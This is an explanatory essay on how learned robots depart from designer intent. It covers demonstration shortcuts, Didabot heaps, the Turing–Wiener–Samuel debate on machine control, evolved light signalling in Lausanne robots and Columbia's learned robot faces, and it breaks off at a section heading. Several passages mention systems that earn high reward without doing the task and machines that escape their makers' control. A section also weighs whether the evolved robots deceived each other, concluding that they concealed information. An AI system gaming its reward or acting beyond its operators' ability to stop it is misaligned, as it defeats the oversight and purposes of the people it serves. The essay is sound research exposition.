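# Designer intent and actual behaviour in learned robots

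## What designers specify and what training decides

A learned robot gets its behaviour partly from rules that people wrote and partly from training, in which a program adjusts a large set of numbers until the robot's actions score well by some standard. Older factory robots repeat motions that an engineer entered one by one, so a person who reads the program can predict fairly exactly what the arm will do next. The builders of a learned robot instead write a training program, and collect data or devise a scoring rule. Training usually produces a neural network, a long calculation whose numbers nobody chose by hand, so even the builders don't know how much of the robot's behaviour they can infer from its design.

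*Designer intent* is what the people who built the robot wanted it to do, whether or not they managed to write it down. A *gap* is a difference between designer intent and what the robot does. Gaps can occur even when nothing is broken. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) separated "errors of functioning", where a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine depart from its design, from "errors of conclusion", where a machine in perfect order types out a false sentence. Errors of conclusion can arise only when the output has some meaning attached to it. Many gaps in learned robots resemble errors of conclusion. For example, a robot may drop a cup even though its motors and network are working correctly.

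### The parts of a learned robot

The builders of a robot arm meant to pick up a cup design its body (the links, motors and gripper) and choose its sensors, usually cameras plus gauges in the joints. Training changes neither, but both limit what training can achieve. *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents* (Pfeifer and Scheier, 1998) describes an experiment in which Stefano Nolfi tried to train networks to tell walls from small cylinders, using the infrared readings of a round robot about 5 cm across. He recorded readings at 180 orientations and 20 distances. His better networks classified 35% of the patterns correctly, and adding units did not help. The main problem was that the readings were ambiguous. For instance, the robot's sensors reached only about 5 cm and none were on its back, so in many positions the readings did not show which object was there.

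The *policy* is the function, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next action. Designers choose its general structure, including its inputs and outputs. Training sets its internal numbers, called *weights*, and a large model has billions of them. When the robot runs, the network computes intermediate numbers called *activations*, which change with every camera image, while the weights normally stay fixed after training.

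A low-level controller sits between the policy and the motors. This code takes a target such as "gripper 2 cm to the left" and calculates, many times a second, how hard each motor should push. Engineers usually write it by hand, based on the physics of the arm, though in some robots training sets the controller too.

Training data and rewards are harder to classify. People record the examples and write the scoring formula. But someone who records two hundred examples in one kitchen also records the height of the table, the light from the window and the spot where the cup usually stands. The robot can learn these details during training, even though nobody wrote them down as instructions.

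Turing asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules describe completely how it will react, whatever its history. He answered that the complete rules stay fixed, and that learning changes rules of "a rather less pretentious kind", which hold only temporarily. In a present-day robot, the training program corresponds to the permanent rules and the weights to the temporary ones. The training program is easy enough to read, but it describes how the weights will change in response to data and contains very little about specific objects such as cups.

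### Imitation, reward and evolution

Training by imitation starts from demonstrations. A *demonstration* is a recording of someone doing the task, which serves as an example for the policy to imitate. Builders often record demonstrations by *teleoperation*, the control of a robot by a person at a distance: the person steers the arm while a computer logs the camera images and the movements. (Companies also use teleoperation simply to run robots, so a film of a skilful robot may be a film of a skilful person.) Training then adjusts the weights to make an error such as this one as small as possible:

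E = (1/N) × Σ (π(oᵢ) − aᵢ)²

Here oᵢ is what the robot sensed at recorded moment i, aᵢ is what the demonstrator did at that moment, π(oᵢ) is what the policy would have done, and N is the number of recorded moments. Because the sum covers only recorded moments, a policy can have zero error and still do anything in a situation that no demonstrator visited.

Training by reward does not require a recording of the right movement. A *reward* is a number the training program assigns to the robot's behaviour, and the goal of training is to make the total as large as possible. The policy attempts the task many times, often in simulation, where falls do no damage. Each complete run, simulated or real, is called a *rollout*. After each batch of rollouts, the program adjusts the weights so that actions that preceded high rewards become more likely.

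Turing had already described the principle and tried it on a small machine with modest success. He also saw that if a teacher communicates only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed, roughly, the number of rewards and punishments given. He therefore wanted a separate, "unemotional" channel for orders in some language. Modern rewards are graded numbers and carry somewhat more information than a yes or a no, but a score of 7.2 still does not show what the designers intended by the formula.

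Artificial evolution works on a population of policies. A program scores each one on the task, discards the poor scorers, copies the good ones with small random changes, and repeats this over many generations. The score, called fitness, serves as the reward, but it usually measures performance over a whole run rather than at each step. Turing compared the structure of a learning machine to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped that people would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it, but this depends on finding the cause.

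Many current robot arms run a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Its builders start with a model pretrained on images and text and train it further, mostly on demonstrations. The written instruction gives a VLA something like Turing's separate channel for orders. But the link between the word "cup" and a movement of the gripper again comes from training, first on a mass of pictures and text that no one on the robot team has read through, and then on recordings of arms at work.

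### Two policies that fit the same demonstrations

Suppose a person steers the arm through 200 demonstrations, and in every one the cup stands 30 cm to the right of the gripper's starting point. If c is the distance to the cup and a is the distance the gripper moves, both in centimetres, then every recording has c = 30 and a = 30.

One policy that fits is "reach 30 cm right", or a = 30. Another is "reach for the cup", or a = c. Both reproduce all 200 demonstrations exactly, so both have an error of zero. There are many more. Take the family

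a = 30 + k(c − 30)

in which k is any number. With k = 0 this is "reach 30 cm right", and with k = 1 it is "reach for the cup". Since c − 30 is zero in every recording, k drops out, and the error is zero whatever its value. Even k = −1 fits, a policy that would send the gripper left whenever someone moved the cup right. Ten thousand further demonstrations with the cup in the same place would rule out none of these.

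If the cup is moved 5 cm further away, to c = 35, the policy "reach for the cup" takes the gripper to 35 cm, but "reach 30 cm right" stops 5 cm short, where the gripper closes on nothing or knocks the cup over.

When the data leave behaviour undetermined, it depends on the structure of the network, its random starting values, and the details of the training procedure, none of which is a decision about cups. Watching the robot succeed under the conditions of the recordings does not show what it will do under others. An inspector who watches 200 flawless rollouts with the cup at 30 cm learns nothing about k.

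The cup's usual position is a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but is not what the designers meant the policy to use. Moving the cup produces a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets later. A shortcut does no visible harm until a distribution shift means the cue no longer predicts the right action.

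If one demonstration is added with the cup at 35 cm, its squared error is (30 + 5k − 35)², or 25(k − 1)², which is zero only when k = 1. Within this family, a single varied example therefore determines k, which ten thousand identical ones could not do. But the family includes only the alternatives that somebody thought to write down. If the cup always stands on a saucer, "reach for the saucer" also fits the enlarged data, and the builders must notice the saucer before they can remove it. Current VLAs, which have far larger training sets, have also been found to rely on shortcuts.

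Turing described learning as a search for a form of behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. He thought there was "probably a very large number of satisfactory solutions", which would give a random search a decent chance of finding one. This is also a problem for designers, because solutions that satisfy the teacher equally well during training can lead to different behaviour afterwards.

### A known program and unexpected heaps

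The problem in the cup example persists even when people can read the policy, as they can in simple machines.

In 1996, Maris and te Boekhorst studied Didabots (short for "didactic robots"), small vehicles with infrared sensors on either side and a tiny neural network that implements one rule, which is to turn right if something stimulates the sensor on the left, and vice versa. Pfeifer and Scheier, who retell the experiment, say the rule was intended for obstacle avoidance. The experimenters put the robots in an arena with styrofoam cubes scattered at random. After about 20 minutes, the cubes had ended up along the wall or in a few heaps.

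The program contains nothing about heaps, cubes or pushing. The robots build heaps because of where their sensors sit. A cube off to one side stimulates a sensor and the robot turns away, as intended. A cube straight ahead is outside the sensors' view, so the robot drives on and pushes it along. When another cube at the side stimulates a sensor, the robot turns away and leaves the cube it was pushing beside the other one. Two cubes together make a third more likely to end up there, so the heap grows. Only the arena changes during this process, because the robots keep no record of what has happened. When the sensors are moved to the front, a robot with the same network avoids the cubes most of the time and builds no heaps.

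A careful engineer could perhaps have predicted the heaps, but only by knowing the angle of the sensors, the size of the cubes and the fact that styrofoam slides when pushed, none of which is in the program. Pfeifer and Scheier describe a starker case, the passive dynamic walker, a pair of mechanical legs that walks down a shallow slope with a strikingly human gait. It has no electronics and therefore no program, though an onlooker might well suppose that one was controlling its steps.

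Pfeifer and Scheier draw what they call the frame-of-reference problem from cases like these. They list the parties to any such study, including the designer, the observer and the robot, and warn against mistaking an observer's description of behaviour for the mechanism that produces it. The Didabots avoid obstacles from the designer's point of view, but look like a cleaning crew to an observer. The robot's sensors deliver only a signal on the left and a signal on the right, and nothing that corresponds to a cube. An observer's description is also partly a choice. Maris and te Boekhorst counted cubes that reached the wall as lost, but a more casual visitor might have thought they had been tidied away.

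Pfeifer and Scheier note that the designer and the observer are often the same person. This is a hazard because someone who knows what a robot is supposed to do will readily see it doing that. The hazard is worst with a *display*, which is a movement, expression, light or utterance that observers take as a signal of a state or an intention. For example, whether a raised arm is a greeting depends partly on how the people watching interpret it.

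They also claim that robots have an advantage over animals as objects of study. A biologist can only describe a rule that might govern an ant, while a roboticist knows the mechanism from having built it. This is true of the Didabots, but much less true of a robot with a learned policy, because its builders made only the training program, which then produced the mechanism.

### Lovelace, Turing, Wiener and Samuel

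People were arguing about whether a machine can depart from its maker's wishes long before robots existed. In 1843 Ada Lovelace, in *Notes by the Translator*, annotated an article on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. To head off exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Read strictly, this describes what the engine can do and doesn't promise that whoever gives the orders will foresee the results. In later debate, people turned it into the stronger claim that a machine can do only what its makers tell it to.

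Turing gave two answers to the stronger claim, that machines can never surprise anyone. First, he said machines surprised him constantly, mostly because he had worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. Second, he thought the claim rested on a fallacy that philosophers and mathematicians are prone to, the assumption that a mind which grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. The Didabots illustrate this second point well, because someone can know their rule without foreseeing its consequences.

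Turing's other answer concerned learning. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict the pupil's behaviour. Even in ordinary computing, where people aim for a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment, he thought they achieve it only with a struggle. He also doubted that people could work out a machine's program from its behaviour. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer an untried number.

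Ten years later the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) turned the point into a warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. His evidence was a checkers program. The programmer supplied a list of factors to weigh, such as the value of the pieces and their mobility, and the machine adjusted the weight on each factor using the record of games won and lost. After 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. He granted that people could perhaps, in principle, understand any machine they build, but he worried that a machine acting faster than its operators can follow may finish before they know they should stop it. He therefore argued that they had better be sure in advance that the purpose they put into it is the one they want.

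Wiener credited the checkers machines to IBM, but Arthur Samuel wrote the program, and he disagreed with Wiener in the same journal that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* preserves a shortened passage from his reply. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, barring the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Four years later, the journalist Gilbert Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, found that Samuel still held this view, although the program by then beat him consistently. Samuel attributed its victories to memory, accuracy and speed. He said it used no technique unknown to people and could not have improved until someone had shown it how.

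Samuel and Wiener largely agree on the facts of the checkers program but disagree about control. For Samuel, it was enough that every step could be traced to something a person supplied. Wiener asked whether a person could foresee the outcome and intervene before it was too late. The arm that reaches 30 cm to the right passes Samuel's test but fails Wiener's. Its behaviour came entirely from what people supplied, since a person put the cup at 30 cm two hundred times, but nobody intended it to ignore the cup. Samuel could reply that the behaviour follows from the programmer's intentions by the programmer's rules, but that would reduce "intention" to "consequence", and people do not intend every consequence of what they write. Wiener has the stronger argument on this point, at least for learned robots.

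Samuel did allow one apparent exception. People might some day build a machine as complex as the brain, which would act independently of them. Researchers had already made devices whose connections strengthened automatically after successful responses, among them Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron. Samuel thought that building a reasonable facsimile of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Today's robot policies are not facsimiles of a brain, so they don't refute his estimate. But they do descend from research like Rosenblatt's, and success in training sets their connections too. Samuel thought people must always show a machine how to proceed, and designers now do this only by showing it how to adjust itself.

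In comments drafted for a review of an earlier Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified". But he quoted with approval Wiener's 1952 opinion that the dangers of the machine are those of human stupidity and human shortcomings in material form, a view compatible with nearly everything a robot builder has to worry about.

### Four places where a gap can open

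A robot can do exactly what its program specifies and still not do what its designer intended, because the written goal is wrong. Wiener imagined a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it months earlier. Robots that earn a high reward without doing the task are the modern form of this problem, and the fault lies in the reward formula.

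Training can produce a gap between intended and actual behaviour even when the goal is right. The robot learned "reach 30 cm right" from faultless demonstrations of the correct task, so inspecting the training program and data labels would not reveal the problem. Detecting it requires changing the scene to see whether the behaviour changes too, or examining the network's activations.

A robot's body and surroundings also affect its behaviour. When researchers moved the Didabots' sensors but left the network unchanged, the robots stopped building heaps. Similarly, a policy that works in simulation can fail on an arm with a worn gripper or on a floor with more grip than the simulated one, so a test on one body shows little about how the policy will behave on another.

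Finally, people may draw the wrong conclusion from a robot that is doing just what its builders planned. A visitor who thought the Didabots wanted to tidy up would be making this mistake. When the builders meant a display to inform people, for example about which way the robot is about to turn, a misreading defeats their intent even if every movement was correct.

One failure can have several of these causes at once, but some simple tests can distinguish them. For example, if an arm keeps missing a cup because of a bent finger, the gripper will miss by about the same distance wherever the cup is, whereas if the policy has learned a fixed position, the miss will grow by a centimetre for each centimetre the cup is moved away from that position.

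## Robots that evolved light signals nobody programmed

Training can produce displays as well as grasping movements. In a series of experiments in Lausanne, small wheeled robots evolved to light up near food or poison, and to drive towards or away from one another's lights. Nobody had written rules for when to light up or how to respond. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) reported the first results in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*. They wanted to know how communication evolves in animals, so they left open which signals, if any, would appear.

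### The arena, the network and the score

Ten robots started at random positions in a 3 m by 3 m arena. A "food" source and a "poison" source stood near two opposite corners. Both glowed red and looked the same from a distance. The food had grey paper under it and the poison had black paper, so a robot could tell the sources apart only by driving onto the paper and detecting its colour with a sensor on the robot's underside. Each robot also had a camera with an all-round view and a ring that could glow blue.

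The policy was a very small network with ten inputs and three outputs. One input jumped to 1 when the robot was on the food paper and another when it was on the poison paper. Both then faded by 5% every 50 milliseconds, which left a trace for a second or two. The other eight inputs gave the amounts of red and blue in each quarter of the camera's view. Two outputs drove the left and right tracks, and the third switched the ring on or off. Every input fed directly into every output, which makes 30 weights. For the ring, the calculation was

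L = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀)

Here the x's are the inputs and the w's are the weights that lead to the ring. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1 with the same sign, so the ring glowed whenever the weighted sum was above zero. A large positive weight on the food input tends to make a robot light up at the food, and a large negative one tends to keep it dark there. The weights between the blue inputs and the tracks similarly determine whether a robot turns towards a light, turns away or ignores it, and the researchers set neither these weights nor those that lead to the ring.

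The weights came from the robot's genome, a string of 240 bits. Eight bits encoded each weight, which allowed 256 values between −1 and 1. In the first generation the bits were random. A trial lasted one minute, or 1,200 cycles of 50 milliseconds. A robot gained a point for every cycle on the food paper and lost one for every cycle on the poison paper, and its fitness was the total over ten trials. Glowing did not directly affect the score, but it could still lower it, because only eight robots fitted around the food at once and they sometimes pushed each other away.

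Each population had 100 colonies of ten robots. After each generation, the program kept 200 of the 1,000 genomes and drew pairs from them at random. Each pair had a 5% chance of being cut at a random point and exchanging pieces. The program then kept one genome of the pair and mutated each bit with a probability of 1%, which comes to two or three mutations per genome. It repeated this process for 500 generations.

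The researchers varied who lived together and who reproduced. A colony contained either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The 200 surviving genomes came either from the highest-scoring individuals, regardless of colony, or from all the members of the 20 highest-scoring colonies. The researchers evolved 20 separate lines from new random genomes for each of the four combinations. The evolution ran in a physics simulation, but they then loaded evolved genomes into real robots and reported the same behaviour.

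### Lights for food and lights for poison

When colonies of clones competed against each other, the robots in 12 of the 20 lines evolved to emit blue light mostly near the food, and those in the other eight mostly near the poison. Robots drove towards blue light in all 12 food-signalling lines and away from it in seven of the eight poison-signalling lines. The program, the score and the arena were the same throughout, so someone who had read all the code could not have known whether blue light would come to mark food or poison. That depended on random starting genomes and random mutations.

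Lines that signalled food scored higher on average (259.6) than lines that signalled poison (197.0). Floreano and colleagues suggest this is because a feeding robot can glow for as long as it stays at the food, and its blue light remains visible when the crowd hides the food's red light. Yet no line in this treatment switched codes during the last 200 generations. In a poison-signalling line, a mutant that glows at the food drives away neighbours that still flee from blue, and a mutant that approaches blue ends up at the poison, where its neighbours still glow. Signal and response would have to change together, and a single mutation rarely changes both.

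Similar codes arose among clones when the best individuals reproduced, and among unrelated robots when the best colonies reproduced. But these robots glowed at the poison only 18.3% and 24.0% of the time respectively, compared with 82.3% among clones selected by colony. Because their poison signal was weaker, these lines had less to lose by changing codes, and four of them switched from signalling poison to signalling food late in their evolution.

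To measure whether the light helped, the researchers also evolved robots whose blue lights did not work. Working lights raised the average score by 7.1% to 16.7% in the three treatments described so far, but lowered it by 4.7% in the remaining treatment, where unrelated robots competed as individuals (Mitri, 2009, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, doctoral thesis).

The scoring rule in that treatment rewarded robots only for being at the food, but it was still the wrong rule for a designer who wanted the whole group to find food. More generally, the review *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (2025) links better performance on the user's objective to a closer match between each robot's interest and the group's welfare.

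### Why the light near the food dimmed but did not go out

The unrelated robots that competed as individuals glowed mostly away from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 lines they tended to drive towards blue light. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) worked out why in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. They used almost the same set-up but added an eleventh input, which brought the genome to 33 weights and 264 bits.

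In the first experiment, a control, every ring glowed at random, half of the time. As the robots got better at finding food and staying there, more of them gathered around it, so more blue light came from that direction. Within about ten generations, robots were driving towards blue. The light had become a *cue*, a by-product of behaviour that other robots can use. The crowd produced enough light without any robot glowing more near the food. Like the Didabots' heaps, the cue came from the positions of bodies rather than from a rule.

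To measure how much the light gave away, the researchers ranked the four quarters of a robot's view by how much blue each contained. They then counted how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the next brightest and so on, up to the moment when the robot reached the food. From the four shares p₁ to p₄ they calculated

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ  and  I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4

The index I is 0 if the food is equally likely to lie in any quarter, and 1 if the brightness ranking always reveals the food's direction. The highest average that robots with evolving lights reached was about 0.12. The index has this value if, for example, the food lies in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time.

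The information in the robots' light signals fell after generation 16. A robot that glowed at the food attracted competitors, lost points and left fewer copies of its genome. At first, robots glowed about half the time everywhere. After generation 52 they consistently glowed less at the food than at the poison, and by the end they glowed at the food about 12% of the time.

Mitri and colleagues attribute the remaining light to a feedback loop. While blue light is a good guide to food, robots follow it closely, so glowing at the food puts a robot at a large disadvantage. Once the light becomes a poor guide, robots follow it less, so that disadvantage shrinks and selection against glowing there weakens. Mutations keep producing robots that glow at the food, and the population settles where mutation and selection balance.

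The evidence for this loop is decent but not overwhelming. Selection against glowing at the food was stronger when attraction to blue was stronger, but the average correlation was only 0.13, and it was significant in 11 of the 20 lines. When the researchers cut mutation and crossover a hundredfold from generation 250 onwards, light emission at the food fell from 12% to 8% of the time, as the explanation predicts. The information in the light did not fall, because the robots foraged better and the larger number at the food made up for each one glowing less often.

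Individual robots also differed widely from the averages. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never glowed at the food, while 11.2% did so more than half of the time. About a third moved away from blue light. Someone who watched a single robot could easily have misjudged the population.

### How the researchers established what the light does

Each robot's network has only about 30 weights, so a patient person could use them to work out when the robot's ring will glow. That calculation would not show how other robots respond to the light, which depends on their own weights and positions, or why the pattern survived 500 generations.

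Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, define a signal as something that affects others' behaviour, evolved because of that effect, and works because the response to it also evolved. Each part of this definition concerns other robots or the past, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

The effect on receivers was the easiest to measure. In the 2007 study, the researchers placed a robot 50 cm from a stationary, glowing one and checked after ten cycles whether it had moved closer or further away. They tested each of a colony's ten robots four times and averaged the results on a scale from −1 (all moved away) to 1 (all approached).

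In the 2010 study, researchers evolved groups of eight robots at five levels of relatedness, with 30 lines at each level. To test whether the light had evolved because of its effect, they repeated the experiment with robots that could not see blue. Among robots that could see blue, more closely related groups scored higher (a correlation of 0.64), but among the others there was no significant relation. Relatedness must therefore have improved the scores through the lights that robots saw.

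This study also measured how reliably the lights led to food, using the camera inputs of robots still looking for it. Reliability rose with relatedness, but the total amount of glowing did not. Counting how often robots lit up would therefore not have distinguished a group whose lights led to food from one whose lights led almost nowhere.

### Whether the robots deceived each other

In 2007, Floreano and colleagues described the lights of the unrelated, individually selected robots as a "deceptive signaling strategy". The press repeated the idea when the 2009 study came out, for instance in National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*. But the 2009 paper describes robots that conceal or suppress information, and Mitri writes in her thesis that they "did not evolve to deceive each other". She reuses much of the 2007 text in the thesis, but changes "deceptive signaling" to "communication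 that decreases performance of receivers".

Her definition does not involve states of mind. A signal is deceptive if it leaves receivers worse off than if they had not perceived it, and a robot that only stays dark at the food does not meet this condition. The remaining light still weakly indicated where the food was, so following it was not a mistake on average.

Working lights lowered the average score by 4.7%, and in the 2010 study unrelated robots that could see blue scored worse than those that couldn't. Mitri attributes the loss to the 2.3% of robots with extreme responses to blue, which averaged 0.01, compared with 0.29 for the best-performing response. But by simple arithmetic, a group that small would lower the overall average by only about 2%, which leaves more than half of the loss unexplained. A more direct test would be to blind robots to blue after they had evolved with sight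 of the light, and see whether their scores rise. "Concealment" seems the better word for what the lights did, but harm to the robots that saw them can't be ruled out.

Neither word implies an intention in the robot. An intention would have to be found in the individual robot, whereas the light's function comes from the history of the population. The selection account requires only that robots that glowed at the food left fewer copies than robots that stayed dark. No robot has to register that others are looking for food or that they could be misled. The networks are poorly equipped to do so, since their inputs are patches of colour and two floor readings, their only memory is a trace that fades within seconds, and there is no layer of calculation between input and output. A robot stays dark because a weighted sum is below zero, and it could do the same alone in the arena, with nobody to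 conceal anything from.

### Later experiments and a criticism

In *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, Wischmann, Floreano and Keller (2012) studied how much the evolved signalling depends on chance. They evolved 20 populations of simulated robots and again obtained distinct ways of signalling. Populations with the more complex strategy foraged less efficiently but won when the researchers made the populations compete. The 2010 and 2012 studies extend the original work but are not independent replications, because they share authors with it.

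*Simulating the Real Origins of Communication* (2014) argues more generally that most such models build in communication from the start by fixing the channel, the roles of sender and receiver, or the forms of the signals. This partly applies to the Lausanne robots. The researchers fixed the channel by giving every robot a blue ring and inputs that registered blue, but they did not decide which robots would send, when they would glow or how the others would respond. *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* (2016) reports a simulation in which signalling evolves even without a score. Agents reproduce when they come close to each other, though the experimenters again supplied the channel.

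## Emo, a robot face that learned its own expressions

People already have firm ideas about what a smile means, unlike the blue lights of the Lausanne robots, which had no meaning before the experiments began. Hod Lipson's Creative Machines Lab at Columbia University has built a series of robot heads whose expressions come partly from training. Eva copied people's faces in 2021, Emo smiled at the same moment as a person in 2024, and a third head moved its lips in time with speech in January 2026. According to Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Lip Sync* (2026), the third head learned to do this "through observational learning rather than via rules". This fairly describes how the robot learned to control its motors, but people decided much more of its behaviour than the phrase suggests.

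### Kismet's written emotions

Kismet, a head that Cynthia Breazeal built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1990s, is a useful comparison because people wrote the rules for its expressions. Its program tracked three numbers: arousal, valence (roughly, how well things were going) and stance (how open the robot was to approach). Written rules determined how events changed them. Together the numbers marked a point in a three-dimensional space, and the designers had assigned ready-made facial postures to certain points. *Smile Like You Mean It* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) notes that Kismet interpolated among these postures, mixing them in proportion. Halfway between a neutral face and a happy one, for example, the corners of the mouth would be half raised.

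Kismet could therefore make faces that nobody had posed, but anyone who could read the three numbers would know why it made them. Chen and colleagues objected that robots with pre-programmed expressions need a lot of trial and error from their designers and can't generalise to new expressions. In 2021 Columbia Engineering reported that Boyuan Chen, who led the software work on Eva, had found the robot's facial movements too complex for predefined rules.

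### Motor babbling and the inverse model

Eva's ten facial motors pull on its soft skin through nylon cords. Chen and colleagues used *motor babbling* to record how these pulls deform the face, rather than working it out by hand. A program sent random commands to the motors and stored each one with a photograph of the resulting face. Each motor could take one of five positions, which allows 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. The program tried 16,000 settings, less than 0.2% of the total, so the network had to generalise to the rest.

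An *inverse model* is a network that takes a picture of a desired face and outputs the motor commands that should produce it. (The physical robot works the other way round, from commands to face, which explains the name.) During training, the network receives a photograph from the babbling and has to output the command behind it. The right answer is already on file, so nobody needs to label the photographs. For each motor, the network outputs five probabilities, one per position, and training tries to minimise

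−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p₁₀)

where pₙ is the probability that the network gave to the true position of motor n. The sum is zero only if the network is certain of the right position for all ten motors.

This model needs a picture of the robot, but a camera pointed at a person delivers a picture of a human face. Chen and colleagues bridged the difference in two steps. First, a program called OpenPose finds 53 *landmarks*, which are points such as the corners of the mouth, and a formula rescales each coordinate from the human face to the robot's:

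r = (h − hₘᵢₙ)(rₘₐₓ − rₘᵢₙ) / (hₘₐₓ − hₘᵢₙ) + rₘᵢₙ

Here h is the coordinate on the person, r is the coordinate on the robot, and the minimum and maximum values come from sample images. If a person's mouth corner is halfway through its range, the formula puts the robot's halfway through its own. Second, a *generative model*, a network that produces images, uses the rescaled landmarks and a photograph of the robot at rest to generate an image of how the robot would look with that expression. The inverse model then turns this image into motor commands.

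Both networks trained only on the babbling data, which contained no human faces and no photographs labelled "smile". Eva smiled because the person it was copying smiled, and training had only taught it how to reproduce the expression.

On photographs of the robot that it had not seen before, the inverse model chose the right motor position 75.9% of the time, against 20% for random guessing. It had trained on real photographs, so drawings from the generative model were a small distribution shift, and with these as input its accuracy fell to 54.6%. That made the full system only slightly more accurate than a single network that went straight from landmarks to commands (52.8%) or the full system with a barely trained inverse model (53.5%). Its commands were also closer to the right ones, at an average distance of 0.83, against 1.03 and 0.98 respectively.

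No correct motor command exists for a human expression, so the researchers tested the copying by running the system on 380 video frames of people and comparing the landmarks on the robot's face with the rescaled human ones. The match was closer than with random commands, but random commands are a weak baseline.

### Smiling at the same time as a person

Eva took up to 0.18 seconds to respond. In *Human-robot facial coexpression*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that delayed mimicry looks disingenuous. They wanted a robot that makes an expression at the same time as the person, which requires predicting the person's expression.

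Emo has 26 motors, cameras in its pupils, and a blue silicone skin. Quartz reports that 30 magnets hold the skin in place. Emo also has two neural networks. One predicts the facial landmarks of the expression that the person opposite is about to make, and the other, an inverse model, converts those landmarks into motor commands. The team trained the inverse model by letting Emo make random movements in front of a camera for a few hours (Evarts, 2024, *Robot, can you say ‘Cheese’?*). The team's released files, *Data and trained models for: Human-robot facial co-expression* (2024), include a sample of the predictive network's input, consisting of nine successive video frames, each reduced to the horizontal and vertical positions of 113 landmarks, or 2,034 numbers in all.

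The predictor learned from nearly 800 videos of people making facial expressions. In thousands of tests on other videos, Emo predicted the expression correctly and made it in time in more than 70% of cases, according to Science News' *This robot can tell when you're about to smile — and smile back* (2024). It could predict a smile about 839 milliseconds before the person smiled.

Emo's network uses the first slight changes in a person's face to predict where the movement will end. It therefore cannot predict an expression before the face has begun to change.

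Hu, Chen and colleagues go further and state that coexpression "requires correct inference of the human's emotional state", but their design does not support this. Both the input and the target are positions of points on a face, and a network can learn that a certain twitch usually precedes raised mouth corners without representing happiness. If a polite smile and a delighted one began with the same movements, Emo would respond to both the same way. The network's activations might still contain something that corresponds to mood, but accurate predictions of facial positions can't establish that.

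### From speech to lip movements

Emo had no voice in 2024, and its lips were not yet good enough for speech. *Learning realistic lip motions for humanoid face robots* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the next system, whose mouth has ten *degrees of freedom*, or independent directions of movement. Four are for the corners of the lips, three for the upper lip, two for the lower lip and one for the jaw. Columbia Engineering says the same head has 26 motors in all. If each degree of freedom in the mouth has its own motor, 16 motors remain for the rest of the head.

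Hu and colleagues turn a sentence into lip movements in four steps:

1. A text-to-speech program converts the sentence into audio.
2. Wav2Lip, an existing program for matching lips to sound, uses the audio to make a synthetic video of the robot's face speaking the sentence.
3. A network called an encoder compresses each frame of the video into 16 numbers.
4. Another network, the *facial action transformer*, converts these numbers into motor commands.

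The encoder is half of a *variational autoencoder*. In an ordinary autoencoder, an encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, called its code, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. A variational one gives each number a mean and a spread, which define a bell curve, and draws a value at random from that curve before decoding. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt image plus a penalty that grows as these curves depart from a standard bell curve. The random draw and the penalty encourage similar mouths to have similar codes. The team trained the autoencoder first on 20,000 photographs of the robot and then on a mixture that included 5,173 synthetic frames. They wanted a synthetic picture of pursed lips to get nearly the same 16 numbers as a photograph of the real robot pursing its lips.

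The photographs again came from motor babbling, but purely random movements rarely look like speech. The team therefore compared each synthetic speech frame with all the real ones and picked the photograph with the closest code:

i* = the i that minimises ‖L′ − Lᵢ‖

where L′ is the code of the synthetic frame and Lᵢ is the code of photograph i. The motor command behind that photograph became an example of a speech movement. The researchers added random noise to the data for variety and repeated the process. After four rounds the movements looked enough like speech.

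The facial action transformer does the work of an inverse model with a short memory. A transformer is a network that relates the items in a sequence to one another. This one receives the two previous motor commands and the codes of the current and next frames, and outputs the current and next commands. Because it takes the recent position of the lips into account, the movement is smoother than if it treated each frame separately. Its training minimises

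(1/N) Σ |Aₜ − Âₜ| + λC

where Aₜ is the correct command at moment t, Âₜ is the network's command, and N is the number of moments. C is an extra penalty for lips that fail to close, and λ sets its weight. The penalty applies to the upper lip, the lower lip and the jaw, and only to errors in one direction. If the lips stay too far open, the error counts again in C, but if they press together too tightly, it does not. Hu and colleagues added the term because viewers easily notice open lips on "b", "p" or "m".

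The networks that Hu and colleagues trained used only real and synthetic pictures of the robot, and knowledge of how human lips move with sound came from Wav2Lip. The announcement simplifies this, saying that the robot first watched itself in a mirror and then learned human lip motion from hours of YouTube videos. It also calls the approach a "vision-to-action" language model, or VLA, but the lip system takes no written instruction about what to do, so it has little in common with the VLAs that run robot arms.

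### How well the lips followed the speech

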